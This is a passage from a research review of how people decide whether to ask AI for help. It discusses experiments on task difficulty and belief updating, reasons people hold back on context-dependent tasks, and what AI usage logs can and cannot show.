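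| What people saw | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One error in ten | $0.27 |
| Three errors in ten | $0.24 |
| Five errors in ten | $0.21 |
| Errors on easy diagrams | $0.23 |
| Errors on hard diagrams | $0.25 |

More errors clearly lowered the bids. Bids differed by about one cent before rounding between errors on easy and hard diagrams, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.161). But the data are also consistent with a difference of about three cents, as much as two additional errors lowered the bids. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a large difference than against a small one.

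There were also some signs of projection. People's general expectations of what AI could do for them changed less favourably after they saw errors on easy diagrams than after they saw errors on hard ones. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid clearly less than those who saw five on hard diagrams. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be repeated.

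Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing *alignment*, how well an AI's abilities match what a user expects, from *clarity*, how well the user understands those abilities. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it without worrying because everyone knows what it can do. In the experiment, errors on simple diagrams were surprising but easy to notice, and people may have cared less about the surprise because they could see the pattern. Errors that depend on something hidden, such as an unusual character in a label, might deter people more.

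The results may also differ from Dreyfuss and Raux's because people saw more of the tool's attempts. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment, people updated their beliefs after a single answer, when how hard the problem was for humans was one of the few clues available, whereas Anthis and colleagues showed people ten attempts and then a summary. People may also have learned something that the average bids don't show. Someone who noticed that the tool failed only on simple diagrams could delegate selectively and well by bidding less for those and more for complex ones, which would leave the average unchanged.

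### Beliefs change slowly and carry over

Biswas and colleagues tracked how people learn about an AI system over many tasks. Each of their 240 participants received ten questions each on grammar, travel planning and pictures, in random order. For each question, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and the AI's. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures.

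After each question, people estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right. The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, which specifies how much new evidence should change a belief. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 60 percent of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen four answers. After a fifth answer, the rule gives

new belief = 60 + (result − 60) / (4 + 1),

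where the result is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer should lower the belief by 12 points, to 48. People moved only 0.52 times as far as the rule requires, which here means a fall of about 6 points, to 54. A right answer should raise the belief to 68, but at the same rate it would rise only to about 64.

To measure how firmly people held their beliefs, the researchers asked them in advance what they would think after a right or a wrong answer from the AI. People changed their minds only about half as much as their predictions implied. This could make them even slower to adjust their use of AI as it improves, since someone who has stopped asking about a kind of task will see few of the good answers that might change their mind.

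The odds of letting the AI answer were about 21 percent higher when a person's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher, and about 14 percent lower when their self-confidence was 10 points higher. Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI matter most, but the two effects are too close in size, and too uncertain, to show which matters more. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, the two judgments were about equally important.

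Beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over between unrelated tasks. People whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions thinking the AI was right 90 percent of the time would start the grammar questions with an estimate about 15 points higher than someone who thought it was right 40 percent of the time, even though the AI got most of the grammar questions wrong.

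Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as a mistake, which seems too strict, because people knew they were dealing with the same AI and couldn't have known that the researchers had set its accuracy separately for each task. But people may also keep generalising despite contrary evidence. In an experiment reported in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing that they weren't. They also tended to overestimate the AI's performance relative to their own. If people rely on one general impression of an AI, they will distinguish less between tasks than its abilities justify.

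### A peak or a steady rise?

Within the range of school mathematics that Dreyfuss and Raux tested, people's predictions imply that the benefit of asking the AI rises steadily as problems get harder. This can't continue indefinitely, because the chance of succeeding alone can't fall below zero. Once people are almost certain to fail alone, any further loss of confidence in the AI makes asking less attractive.

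We can show this with item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised tests, which Dreyfuss and Raux used as the basis for their model of projection. A common version is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^(difficulty − ability)),

where *e* is about 2.718. Suppose a person rates their own ability at 0 and the AI's at 2, and assumes that the same tasks are hard for both. These ratings are invented, and the calculation is not from their paper.

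| Difficulty | Expected success alone | Expected success of the AI | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 98% | 10 points |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 38 points |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 38 points |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 10 points |

The AI's advantage is greatest on tasks of middling difficulty. The person and the AI would both almost certainly succeed on the easiest tasks and probably fail on the hardest. If this person asks for help only when it would add at least 15 points of accuracy, they will ask at the three middle levels and not at either end. Projection can therefore produce an inverted U even when the tasks don't differ in structure or context.

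If the person instead believed that the AI was right 88 percent of the time at every level, its advantage would keep rising, to 86 points at the highest difficulty. These two judgments can make use of the AI fall again only if people believe that its chances drop faster than their own beyond some point, not just that it does somewhat worse on harder tasks.

The German survey offers weak evidence of such a belief. In wave 3, confidence in AI results fell only slightly from simple to difficult problems, then sharply from difficult to complex ones. But the sample was tiny, and the survey measured how many people trusted the AI, not how likely each person thought it was to be right.

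For tasks that contain all the necessary facts, requests for help now seem more likely to rise steadily with difficulty than to peak, at least for the problems most people meet at work or in their studies. AI can solve increasingly hard problems of this kind, so people will probably come to expect it to fail only on problems harder than those they would normally bring to it. This may happen slowly if they update their beliefs as cautiously as Biswas and colleagues' participants did. The same reasoning doesn't apply to tasks with missing context, because a person may doubt that an AI can choose a good gift for a colleague, however easy the choice seems.

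Experiments that let people choose whether to use AI haven't yet settled whether use peaks at intermediate difficulty. Yu and colleagues found more AI use on harder tasks than on easy ones, but they compared only two levels of difficulty, and it takes at least three to show a peak. A direct test would let people choose whether to ask for help at several levels, including some where they expect the AI to fail, and record their confidence in themselves and in the AI before each choice.

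## Why people hold back on context-dependent tasks

Someone may think an AI system reasons well and still not ask it what gift to buy for a colleague. They would have to describe the colleague, which takes effort and may not be fully possible. They would find it hard to check whether the suggestion was good. They might think that choosing a gift calls for a human. Or they might enjoy choosing it and want the choice to be their own.

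People may hold back because the context is hard to describe or the answer is hard to check. Both are problems of task-technology fit, since they depend on what the tool can do with the task. Fit does not explain reluctance that comes from enjoyment or ownership, because someone who likes choosing gifts would still want to choose them if the AI never made a mistake. Others may believe that a human should do the task, which is a matter of fit only if they think the AI would do it badly. Hümmer and colleagues explain low use on contextual tasks by fit alone, so their explanation is incomplete if much of the reluctance has other causes.

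### Putting the context into words

To get useful advice on reorganising a team, a manager has to remember the relevant facts, realise that the AI doesn't have them, and write them down. This work counts as part of the effort of prompting in the decision rule for asking.

Some of what the manager knows may also be tacit, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for knowledge that people can't fully put into words. A manager may sense that two people would work badly together without being able to say why. Even a long prompt will then leave out part of what the decision depends on, which makes the AI less likely to be right.

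In *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, Wang and Liu (2025) asked 14 people, aged 20 to over 80, to plan something with ChatGPT, such as a fitness routine, a birthday party or a way to get on better with a girlfriend. They turned off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, so participants had to describe their circumstances themselves.

Of the 89 prompts participants sent, only 11 were mainly requests for a plan, while 20 mainly gave background or preferences and 33 were requests for more detail or changes. These counts partly reflect the study's design, because participants based 29 of the prompts on templates from the researchers, some of which were for adding details or preferences. Someone planning a trip to Japan called the first plan "very general" and told ChatGPT to ask more questions. Another person was due to land in Salt Lake City at 10 pm, but ChatGPT planned for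 a daytime arrival.

These participants had agreed to use ChatGPT and received $30 for a session of about two hours. The study therefore shows that supplying context takes work, but not how many people avoid asking AI for help because of it.

*Auditing Student-AI Collaboration* (Dan, 2026) compared how much students want to use AI with how much they say they use it. The 44 participants were taking an online master's degree in computer science at Georgia Tech and used AI for coursework at least occasionally. For each of 12 academic tasks, they rated how much AI should ideally do and how much they relied on it, each on a five-point scale. On most tasks, they wanted more AI than they used. Some of the largest gaps were for personalised study plans, flashcards and recommendations of learning resources.

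Dan attributes these gaps to the need for context and personalisation. This explanation fits study plans, which depend on the student's timetable and weak subjects, better than flashcards, for which a student can paste in the notes. The students didn't name the problem themselves. When Dan asked for their main concern about using AI for study plans, the most common answer was "None". Dan lists inaccurate information, academic misconduct and reduced critical thinking as concerns, so a student who found it tedious to explain their situation had no obvious way to say so.

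### Checking an answer without an agreed test

A manager can't check an AI's plan for a reorganisation the way a student can check a linear-programming answer against the problem's constraints. The manager will see how the chosen plan turns out, but not how the alternatives would have gone. To check the AI's suggestion beforehand, the manager may have to do most of the work, as with a short sum.

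Dan's results suggest that students can be discouraged from using AI when its answers are hard to check, even if no context is missing. Students used AI for debugging code about as much as they wanted to, and they could test the result by running the program. Their use fell further short of what they wanted for step-by-step quantitative problems, which usually contain all the necessary facts. Dan attributes this to students finding errors in reasoning hard to detect. If that is right, people will use AI less for some difficult, well-structured tasks than the claim predicts.

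Missing context can make some mistakes easier to catch. The traveller with the late flight could see at once that ChatGPT's plan was wrong because it ignored the arrival time. Another of Wang and Liu's participants was less able to judge ChatGPT's figures for calories and protein, so they asked for the source and talked about checking with the Mayo Clinic, an American medical centre. People are often well placed to reject advice that doesn't suit their lives, but find it harder to tell whether advice that seems suitable is any good.

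### Thinking that a task calls for a human

Research on this reason predates chatbots like ChatGPT. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarised six experiments with over 56,000 participants. They distinguished objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, from subjective ones, which are open to interpretation and depend more on opinion or intuition. In one experiment, people saw online ads for advice from either an algorithm or a human. For financial advice, 1.6 percent clicked on the algorithm's ad and 1.8 percent on the human's. For dating advice, the figures were 0.5 and 2.1 percent.

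Good financial advice also depends on personal context, such as the client's debts and plans for children, so missing context can't easily explain why people avoided the algorithm only for dating. Another experiment by Castelo and colleagues separates missing context from perceived subjectivity more cleanly, because everyone had to predict the same stock index. The researchers told some people that stock prices depend on numerical indicators and others that feelings and intuition drive them. On the researchers' measure of reliance, people scored 0.41 when the task seemed objective and 0.22 when it seemed subjective. Among people who had read that algorithms can create art and understand emotions, the scores were 0.40 and 0.36.

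The algorithm had the same information in every condition, so people relied on it less because of how they saw the task. Their reluctance also nearly disappeared when they thought machines could handle feelings. In this experiment, at least, people seem to have preferred a human largely because they doubted the algorithm's ability, so the preference was a matter of perceived fit.

In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) proposed a broader framework in which willingness to delegate depends on four factors: motivation to do the task, its difficulty, the risk if it goes wrong, and trust in the AI. They collected 100 tasks, from scheduling a meeting to serving on a jury. About five people rated each task as something they would do themselves and chose one of four arrangements, from no AI to full automation. Another group rated the same tasks as work they would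 ask someone else to do. People usually wanted a human to lead with help from AI, and no task had an average rating close to full automation.

Trust predicted these preferences best. For people's own tasks, belief in the AI's ability explained 27 percent of the variance on its own, and belief that it would protect their interests and share their values explained 23 percent. People also wanted less AI when a task required social skills (9 percent) or creativity (5 percent). Risk, motivation and the effort a task required had no significant relationship with preferences after a correction for the number of tests. The importance of trust isn't surprising, since saying you trust an AI to do a task is close to saying you would let it. The results for social skills and creativity are more informative because they concern the task itself.

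### Preferences across everyday life

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of survey for AI agents. Between April and July 2026, they asked 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

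| Area | Average preference | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Finding a restaurant |
| Communication | 2.37 | Scheduling an appointment |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practising a language |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding a recipe |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Managing subscriptions |
| Work | 1.96 | Reviewing job applicants |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Finding explanations for symptoms |
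| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing a story |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Finding ways to cope with stress |

This order only partly matches how much the tasks depend on context. Travel ranks highest, even though finding a restaurant depends on tastes, budget and who is coming. But most of those facts are easy to state, and a poor meal does little harm. The low rating for mental health fits the claim better, but even there people gave the AI at least a little of the task in 68 percent of answers.

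Trust was again the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. People who trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale wanted about 0.47 points more automation, with the other measured factors held equal. People also wanted more automation if they wanted the AI to lead, had used AI for the task before, or expected to save money.

Because the researchers adjusted for the area of life, these estimates mainly explain why people differ over similar tasks. They don't directly explain why mental health ranks below travel. Average trust in AI was 0.83 points lower for mental health than for travel. As a rough estimate, if the same relationship held between areas, that gap would lower the preference by about 0.4 points, less than half of the actual 0.9-point difference.

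The main question also told people to suppose that the AI could do the whole task. If they took this literally, any remaining reluctance should have come from something other than doubts about its ability. They probably didn't take it entirely literally, given how strongly trust predicted what they wanted. Wheeler and colleagues asked people who wanted little or no automation why. The options included discomfort with sharing information, a need for human empathy and enjoyment of the task, but the paper doesn't report how many people chose each one.

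### Enjoying the task and owning the decision

Lubars and Tan's clearest example of an enjoyable task that people prefer to do themselves is reading bedtime stories to their child. People rated it 4.8 out of 5 for being fun, interesting or meaningful, and wanted little AI involvement (1.8 on a scale from 1 to 4). Scheduling a business meeting scored 2.6 for enjoyment and 3.0 for desired AI involvement. People thought the AI would be only slightly worse at reading stories than at scheduling meetings, so its perceived ability hardly explains the difference. But each average comes from about five people, and across all 100 tasks, enjoyment explained only about 1 percent of the variance in preferences.

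Wheeler and colleagues found a clearer but still small effect. People who worried that automating a task would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted less automation. Going from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" lowered the preference for automation by about 0.3 points, while going from the lowest to the highest level of trust raised it by 1.9.

People also enjoy tasks that don't depend on context. They might refuse help with reading a bedtime story aloud, which is easy and has all its words on the page, or with a sum if they like mental arithmetic. Enjoyment can therefore lower AI use anywhere on the inverted U, including for the difficult, well-structured puzzles that many people do for fun.

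Similarly, students may keep a task to themselves because they want to do the thinking. When Dan's participants considered using AI to brainstorm essay ideas, their main concern by far was reduced critical thinking. This reason also has little to do with context, since writing an essay, like composing a fugue, needn't depend on hidden facts.

People who want to own a decision have more reason to avoid delegating it than to avoid asking an AI about it, since they can still decide for themselves after asking. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who wanted at least some AI involvement described how the AI should work. For emotional distress, they asked for help or support, such as "a sounding board", in about 92 percent of descriptions. For scheduling appointments, they asked the AI to carry out the task itself in 77 percent. They explicitly kept the right to review, approve or decide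 in only 9 percent of all descriptions, although many may have taken that right for granted.

Park and colleagues' study of everyday dilemmas, which found that people were more willing to consult an AI than to let it act, offers another sign that people use AI advice to help them think. Participants chose among three AI advisers built around their own values. The most common choice (40 percent) was an adviser that appealed to the values they cared about but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. For example, it might tell someone who puts family first that a promotion would help them provide for their children. People who only wanted the AI to decide for them would have little reason to prefer this adviser.

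Hümmer and colleagues' proposition is about consulting AI, so people's wish to stay in charge supports it only weakly. If that wish were the main reason for holding back, we would expect people to ask AI about contextual matters quite often but seldom let it act on them.

### People do ask for personal advice

Many people ask chatbots for personal advice, which is the most obvious counterexample to the claim that people hold back on context-dependent tasks. Whether to leave a partner or take a job depends on facts that a chatbot lacks until the user supplies them, and there is no agreed way to tell which choice is right.

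Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6 percent, people sought personal guidance, which Anthropic defined as asking what they should do in their own lives. It excluded requests for facts or general opinions. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?*, 27 percent of the guidance conversations concerned health and wellness, 26 percent careers, 12 percent relationships and 11 percent personal finance. Relationship advice made up about 0.7 percent of all the conversations.

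Whether 6 percent is a lot depends on how often people face such decisions. Someone might look up twenty facts in a week but wonder about changing jobs once a year. Even if they asked Claude every time, job advice would be a tiny share of their conversations. An earlier Anthropic study found that people who seek interpersonal advice from Claude are often at a turning point, such as a career change or trouble in a romantic relationship. Most people reach such points only occasionally.

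A Korean news report by 김 (2026), *"사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* ("I like you better than people"), describes two surveys. In an American survey by the Washington Post and Elon University, 27 percent of 1,000 regular AI users said they turn to chatbots for personal, emotional or social questions. These users were chosen from 4,000 adults, so the figure seems to describe regular users rather than adults in general. In the other survey, of 1,110 young Korean job-seekers, 70 percent had confided in generative AI, and 76 percent of those had acted on its advice. When asked where they turn first with a worry, 31 percent said friends, 26 percent AI, 18 percent family and 4 percent a professional counsellor.

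Health questions also depend on a person's history. Some Americans use chatbots to make their own diagnoses, and nearly everyone who uses them for health finds the information helpful, according to the Pew Research Center report *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026). But the public is more doubtful about emotional support. In a companion article, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026), more people said chatbots hurt than help those who use them for social and mental health support.

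The decision rule compares asking an AI with working alone, but for personal problems the alternative is often to ask another person, which has its own drawbacks. One of Wang and Liu's participants found it hard to open up because "a friend may leak your information". Others valued having a private place to think that was always available. A chatbot is also free or cheap, which may matter a great deal. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, respondents valued a one-time AI service at zero dollars in 44 percent of answers about mental health tasks, the highest share for any area.

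Describing the context may also be less of a burden for personal problems, because the user already knows most of the facts and would have to explain many of them to a counsellor too. Putting a worry into words can itself help. One participant, a doctoral student anxious about a dissertation, said that ChatGPT asked about the cause of the anxiety and "I started to think about it myself". A manager who has to summarise six months of office history for a chatbot probably benefits less from explaining the context.

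People ask AI for personal advice despite missing context and having no way to test the answer, when they have the facts to hand and a reason not to ask a friend. They could still use AI less for context-dependent tasks than for others. Most of the regular users in the American survey apparently don't ask chatbots personal questions, but to make the comparison we would need to know how many of them use AI for difficult, well-structured tasks.

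### What memory and file access change

A chatbot with memory keeps facts from earlier conversations, and one with file access can read documents, messages or a calendar. An agent can also look for missing facts itself, for example by searching old emails before it suggests a gift. These features all reduce how much the user has to type, but they help with some kinds of context more than others.

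| Missing fact | Where it is | How the AI could get it |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague got a scarf last year | An old email | File access |
| The user likes to spend about 20 euros | An earlier conversation | Memory |
| An expensive gift would embarrass her | The user's head | The user says so, perhaps when asked |
| Two people would work badly together | The manager's intuition | The manager may be able to explain part of it |
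| What the manager wants from a reorganisation | Nowhere yet | The manager has to decide first |

An older study of bank customers illustrates how access can affect whom people ask for help. In *AI customer service*, Xu, Shieh and colleagues (2020) report three experiments with a bank in Taiwan. In the last one, 100 people put questions to both the bank's chatbot and a human agent. They were more willing to use the chatbot for simple questions, such as what to do when a credit card expires, but preferred the human for complex ones, such as how to get a cash advance abroad. Xu and colleagues attribute this to how well people thought each could solve problems, rather than to access.

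The complex questions were fairly well structured, since the bank has definite rules about fees and cash advances. In the conversation about cash advances that the paper prints, the human agent explained that the answer depended on whether the customer had already activated the service, and offered to set it up. The chatbot gave a general instruction and a menu, and said it could check the customer's information only after "verification", which confused the customer. The human agent may have seemed better at solving problems partly because they had access to the customer's account. A modern assistant with the same access might do much better than this chatbot did.

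People want AI systems to know more about them. Wang and Liu's participants wished that ChatGPT would remember their circumstances, and in 16 percent of the descriptions in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people asked the AI to adapt to their preferences, history or situation. Neither study shows that people ask for help more often once they have such a system. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do slightly more of that task, but they may have tried it because they were already keen. Stronger evidence would come from giving the same people an assistant with and without access to their files and counting how often they consult it on context-dependent tasks.

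If people hold back because explaining the context takes effort, they should use AI more for these tasks as it gains better access to that context, and the right-hand side of the inverted U should flatten. Better access would do little about the other reasons. A manager still couldn't test a reorganisation in advance, and a parent who enjoys reading bedtime stories wouldn't stop just because an AI had learned the child's favourite characters.

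Giving an AI access also means sharing more information. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, concern about privacy was highest for mental health and personal finance, at 3.3 out of 5 for both. Yet people who worried more about privacy didn't want significantly less automation once the researchers accounted for trust and other factors. Privacy may still matter, because worry about personal data could reduce use by lowering trust. The tasks were also hypothetical, so nobody had to connect a bank account. Personal finance divided people more than most areas: 19 percent of answers wanted the AI to do none of the task, and 17 percent wanted it to do everything.

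## What usage records show

AI companies hold records of millions of real conversations, far more than any survey or experiment covers. But these records include only the tasks people brought to the AI, not the sums they did in their heads or the gifts they chose without help. The claim about AI use concerns the share of each kind of task that people bring to AI, and calculating that share requires a count of all the tasks they faced, which the records don't contain.

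### One log, two habits

This invented example covers one person's month.

| Kind of task | Tasks faced | Brought to AI | Share of the log | Rate of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 200 | 20 | 50% | 10% |
| Difficult and well structured | 20 | 12 | 30% | 60% |
| Context-dependent | 40 | 8 | 20% | 20% |

Simple tasks make up half of the log, but this person's rate of use follows the inverted U. A second person could have the same log but have faced only 25 simple tasks, 20 difficult ones and 20 contextual ones. Their rates would be 80, 60 and 40 percent, a steady fall instead of an inverted U.

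Comparing two kinds of task doesn't require the full counts, because shares are enough:

relative rate of use = (ratio of shares in the log) / (ratio of tasks faced).

For the first person, (30/50) / (20/200) = 6, so they were six times as likely to ask for help with a difficult task as with a simple one. This matches their rates of 60 and 10 percent. An outside estimate of how people divide their work between difficult and simple tasks can therefore replace the missing counts.

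The number of tasks people could ask for help with can also change from week to week. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The increase came from people having more tax work to do, rather than an eightfold rise in their willingness to ask AI about it.

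### Thousands of job tasks

In *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana looked for features that heavily used tasks have in common. They used a public dataset in which Anthropic matched about four million Claude conversations to O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation. A typical entry is "analyze data to determine feasibility of product proposals". They measured how much each task was used by its share of all the conversations.

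They then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read each task description and rate the task from 1 to 10 on 35 features, such as how predictable its outcomes are and how much its parts depend on one another. They averaged these ratings in groups of five to get seven broader scores, including routine, creativity and complexity.

Use was concentrated in a small share of tasks. Five percent of the tasks, about 176 of 3,514, accounted for 59 percent of the conversations. The most used task accounted for 4.8 percent of conversations and the median task for 0.006 percent. This doesn't show that people were selective about what they delegated, since some tasks are much more common than others and programmers used Claude heavily.

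The researchers also sorted the tasks into three groups with similar scores.

| Group | Routine | Cognitive demand | Creativity | Share of tasks | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic problem solving | 3.4 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 60% | About 70% |
| Procedural and analytical work | 5.8 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 29% | About 25% |
| Standardised operational tasks | 7.1 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 11% | About 5% |

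The last column is a reconstruction. The paper gives average shares of 3.31 percent per task for the first group and 2.45 percent for the second, but 2,100 tasks at 3.31 percent each would add up to almost 7,000 percent. Moving the decimal point two places to the left gives totals that fit the rest of the data.

The low use of AI for standardised tasks fits the claim that people use it less on simple tasks. The real difference may be larger than it appears in the log, which doesn't record how often people do each task. People presumably do repetitive tasks more often, so these tasks should take up a larger share of the log if people used AI at the same rate for every task. But routine tasks aren't necessarily easy, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that other software may already handle many of them.

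Procedural and analytical work is the closest match to "difficult and well structured", so if the claim is right, use should be highest there. But average use per task was lower in that group than in the more open-ended group. This is only weak evidence against a peak at structured tasks, because a few very heavily used tasks produced the open-ended group's higher average, and nobody knows how often people faced the tasks in either group.

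### What a correlation of 0.17 can support

Of the 35 features, the need to generate ideas had the strongest positive correlation with use (+0.173), followed by information processing (+0.157) and originality (+0.151). The strongest negative correlations were with predictable outcomes (−0.135) and repetition (−0.131). These are rank correlations, which measure whether tasks that rank higher on a feature also tend to rank higher on use.

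A correlation of 0.17 among 3,514 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance, which would typically produce values of about 0.02. But the relationship is weak. If we picked two tasks at random, the one needing more idea generation would be the more used of the two about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip, assuming the ranks follow the usual bell-shaped pattern.

A correlation also can't show an inverted U. If use rose to the middle of a scale and fell by the same amount afterwards, the correlation would be zero. Testing for a peak would require comparing average use at each level of difficulty. Isolating difficulty would be hard with these ratings, because cognitive demand, complexity and decision making all correlate above 0.75 with one another.

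Scoring by a language model adds two kinds of error. Random mistakes make correlations look weaker than they are. If the ratings and the measure of use each had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variance in each was real, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as about 0.17. Systematic mistakes can create a correlation that isn't there. How well a task seems to suit AI may influence Gemini's ratings of its other features, and one of the 35 features it rated was "susceptibility to automation". Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may be biased and are only a proxy for human judgment.

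A language model also matched the conversations to tasks, which is hard to do precisely. In a later Anthropic study of scientists, researchers tested their classifier on 5,000 artificial transcripts with known labels. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* ("Report analysing 200,000 scientific research sessions"; 박, 2026) reports that the classifier chose the right scientific field 83 percent of the time but the right task only 69 percent. Broad categories are therefore safer to interpret than individual tasks. Labels for visible actions can be more accurate. When Anthropic compared labels for its coding agent, Claude Code, with automatic records, over 90 percent of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes.

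### Comparing use with working time

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. The researchers compared each activity's share of sessions with an imperfect outside estimate of its share of research time, which excludes teaching and other duties. The table uses figures from 박 and from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Each ratio is the share of sessions divided by the share of time.

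| Activity | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions | Ratio, Claude | Ratio, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Data analysis is often difficult and fairly well structured, and it made up a larger share of scientists' Claude use than of their working time, which agrees with the claim. The low figure for ideas also agrees, since a request for a hypothesis doesn't determine which hypothesis is right. But writing, which also lacks a definite test of success, had the highest ratio of use to time in the general product. Use for data gathering was low largely because the work is often physical.

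The study of scientists and the one by Agarwal and colleagues measured different things, which may be why their results for ideas look opposite. Agarwal and colleagues correlated use with how much idea generation a task needs, across all occupations, and didn't adjust for how often people do each task. The study of scientists counted sessions mainly about finding ideas and compared them with time spent. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* counts people instead, and reports that 68 percent of the scientists it covers had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. A scientist who asks once about an idea and thirty times about wording counts toward the 68 percent but adds little to the share of sessions about ideas.

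Anthropic suggested that some scientists prefer to develop ideas themselves, and that ideas may come up in sessions labelled as something else. The first explanation is plausible because the 528 scientists in the study's accompanying survey, mostly active AI users, ranked work on ideas and hypotheses as the most important for their results.

The same study comes close to the test that fit theory needs, because a language model rated how capable AI is at each research task and the researchers compared these ratings with use. Tasks in the top fifth had about twice as many Claude sessions as their share of time would predict, and four times as many Claude Code sessions. Tasks in the bottom fifth had hardly any. This supports the idea that people use AI where it fits, but most physical tasks are in the bottom fifth, so part of the result simply reflects that scientists don't ask a chatbot to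 do physical work.

Time is also a questionable denominator for measuring how often people decide to ask for help. A day-long experiment might involve one such decision, and an hour of editing might involve twenty. And the time estimates come from a dataset built with a language model.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of a sample of 15 million Gemini interactions, found that scientific occupations account for a larger share of use than of jobs. Scientists may have more tasks suited to AI, or they may be quicker to try new tools. The comparison can't show which tasks they choose to do without AI.

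### Harder tasks fail more often

Since January 2026, Anthropic has rated conversations as well as matching them to job tasks. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about each anonymised conversation in a sample from November 2025. Claude estimated the user's and the AI's skills, how complex the task was, how much the AI decided for itself, whether the conversation succeeded, and whether it was for work, study or personal life. Complexity includes how long the task would take a person without AI, so it is closer to difficulty than to missing context.

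The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that success fell as tasks became more complex. According to *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), a summary of the findings, Claude succeeded on 66 percent of college-level tasks and made them 12 times faster, compared with 9 times for high-school-level tasks.

A lower success rate doesn't necessarily make people ask for help less, because AI can still save them more time on a harder task. Suppose a high-school task takes 18 minutes alone and a college task takes 60. At the speeds Anthropic reports, Claude cuts these to 2 and 5 minutes. If Claude fails at the college task a third of the time and the person then does it alone, the task takes about 25 minutes on average, a saving of 35. Even if Claude never fails at the high-school task, it saves only 16. The success rate is also Anthropic's, but the 18 and 60 minutes are hypothetical. The example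 leaves out time spent checking, which could change the result for work that is hard to verify.

The 66 percent success rate covers only the college-level tasks that people chose to bring to Claude. If people held back tasks they expected Claude to fail, its success rate on all college-level work would be lower.

### Choosing a model and seeing the price

The logs do have a complete denominator for the choice of Claude version. Every conversation uses some version, so each version's share of conversations is a true rate of use. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a report on usage in February 2026, found that paying users chose Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, for 55 percent of computing and mathematical tasks and 45 percent of educational ones. People do seem to match the model to the task, but only loosely.

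The Opus share in the chat product was 1.5 percentage points higher for every extra $10 an hour paid in a task's occupation. The increase was 2.8 points among developers who build Claude into their own software through its programming interface. Developers pay by the amount of text processed, which may make them more selective. They also write programs that run the same task many times, which gives them another reason to choose a model carefully.

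Visible prices may also change how people ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of AI and competitive programmers, cites Wang and Lee's (2026) analysis of 1.8 million prompts. When users could see what their use cost, they moved from letting the model search for a solution to guiding it with detailed prompts. They handed over less of the thinking, but it isn't clear whether they also brought different kinds of task. The result suggests that pricing affects how much people delegate, so logs from a flat-rate subscription may not represent people who pay for each request.

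### Looking for missing context

None of the 35 features that Gemini rated measures whether a task depends on facts missing from its description. The closest are five features about social skills, such as reading other people's feelings. All five had near-zero correlations with AI use, which isn't evidence either way about whether people use AI less for socially demanding tasks.

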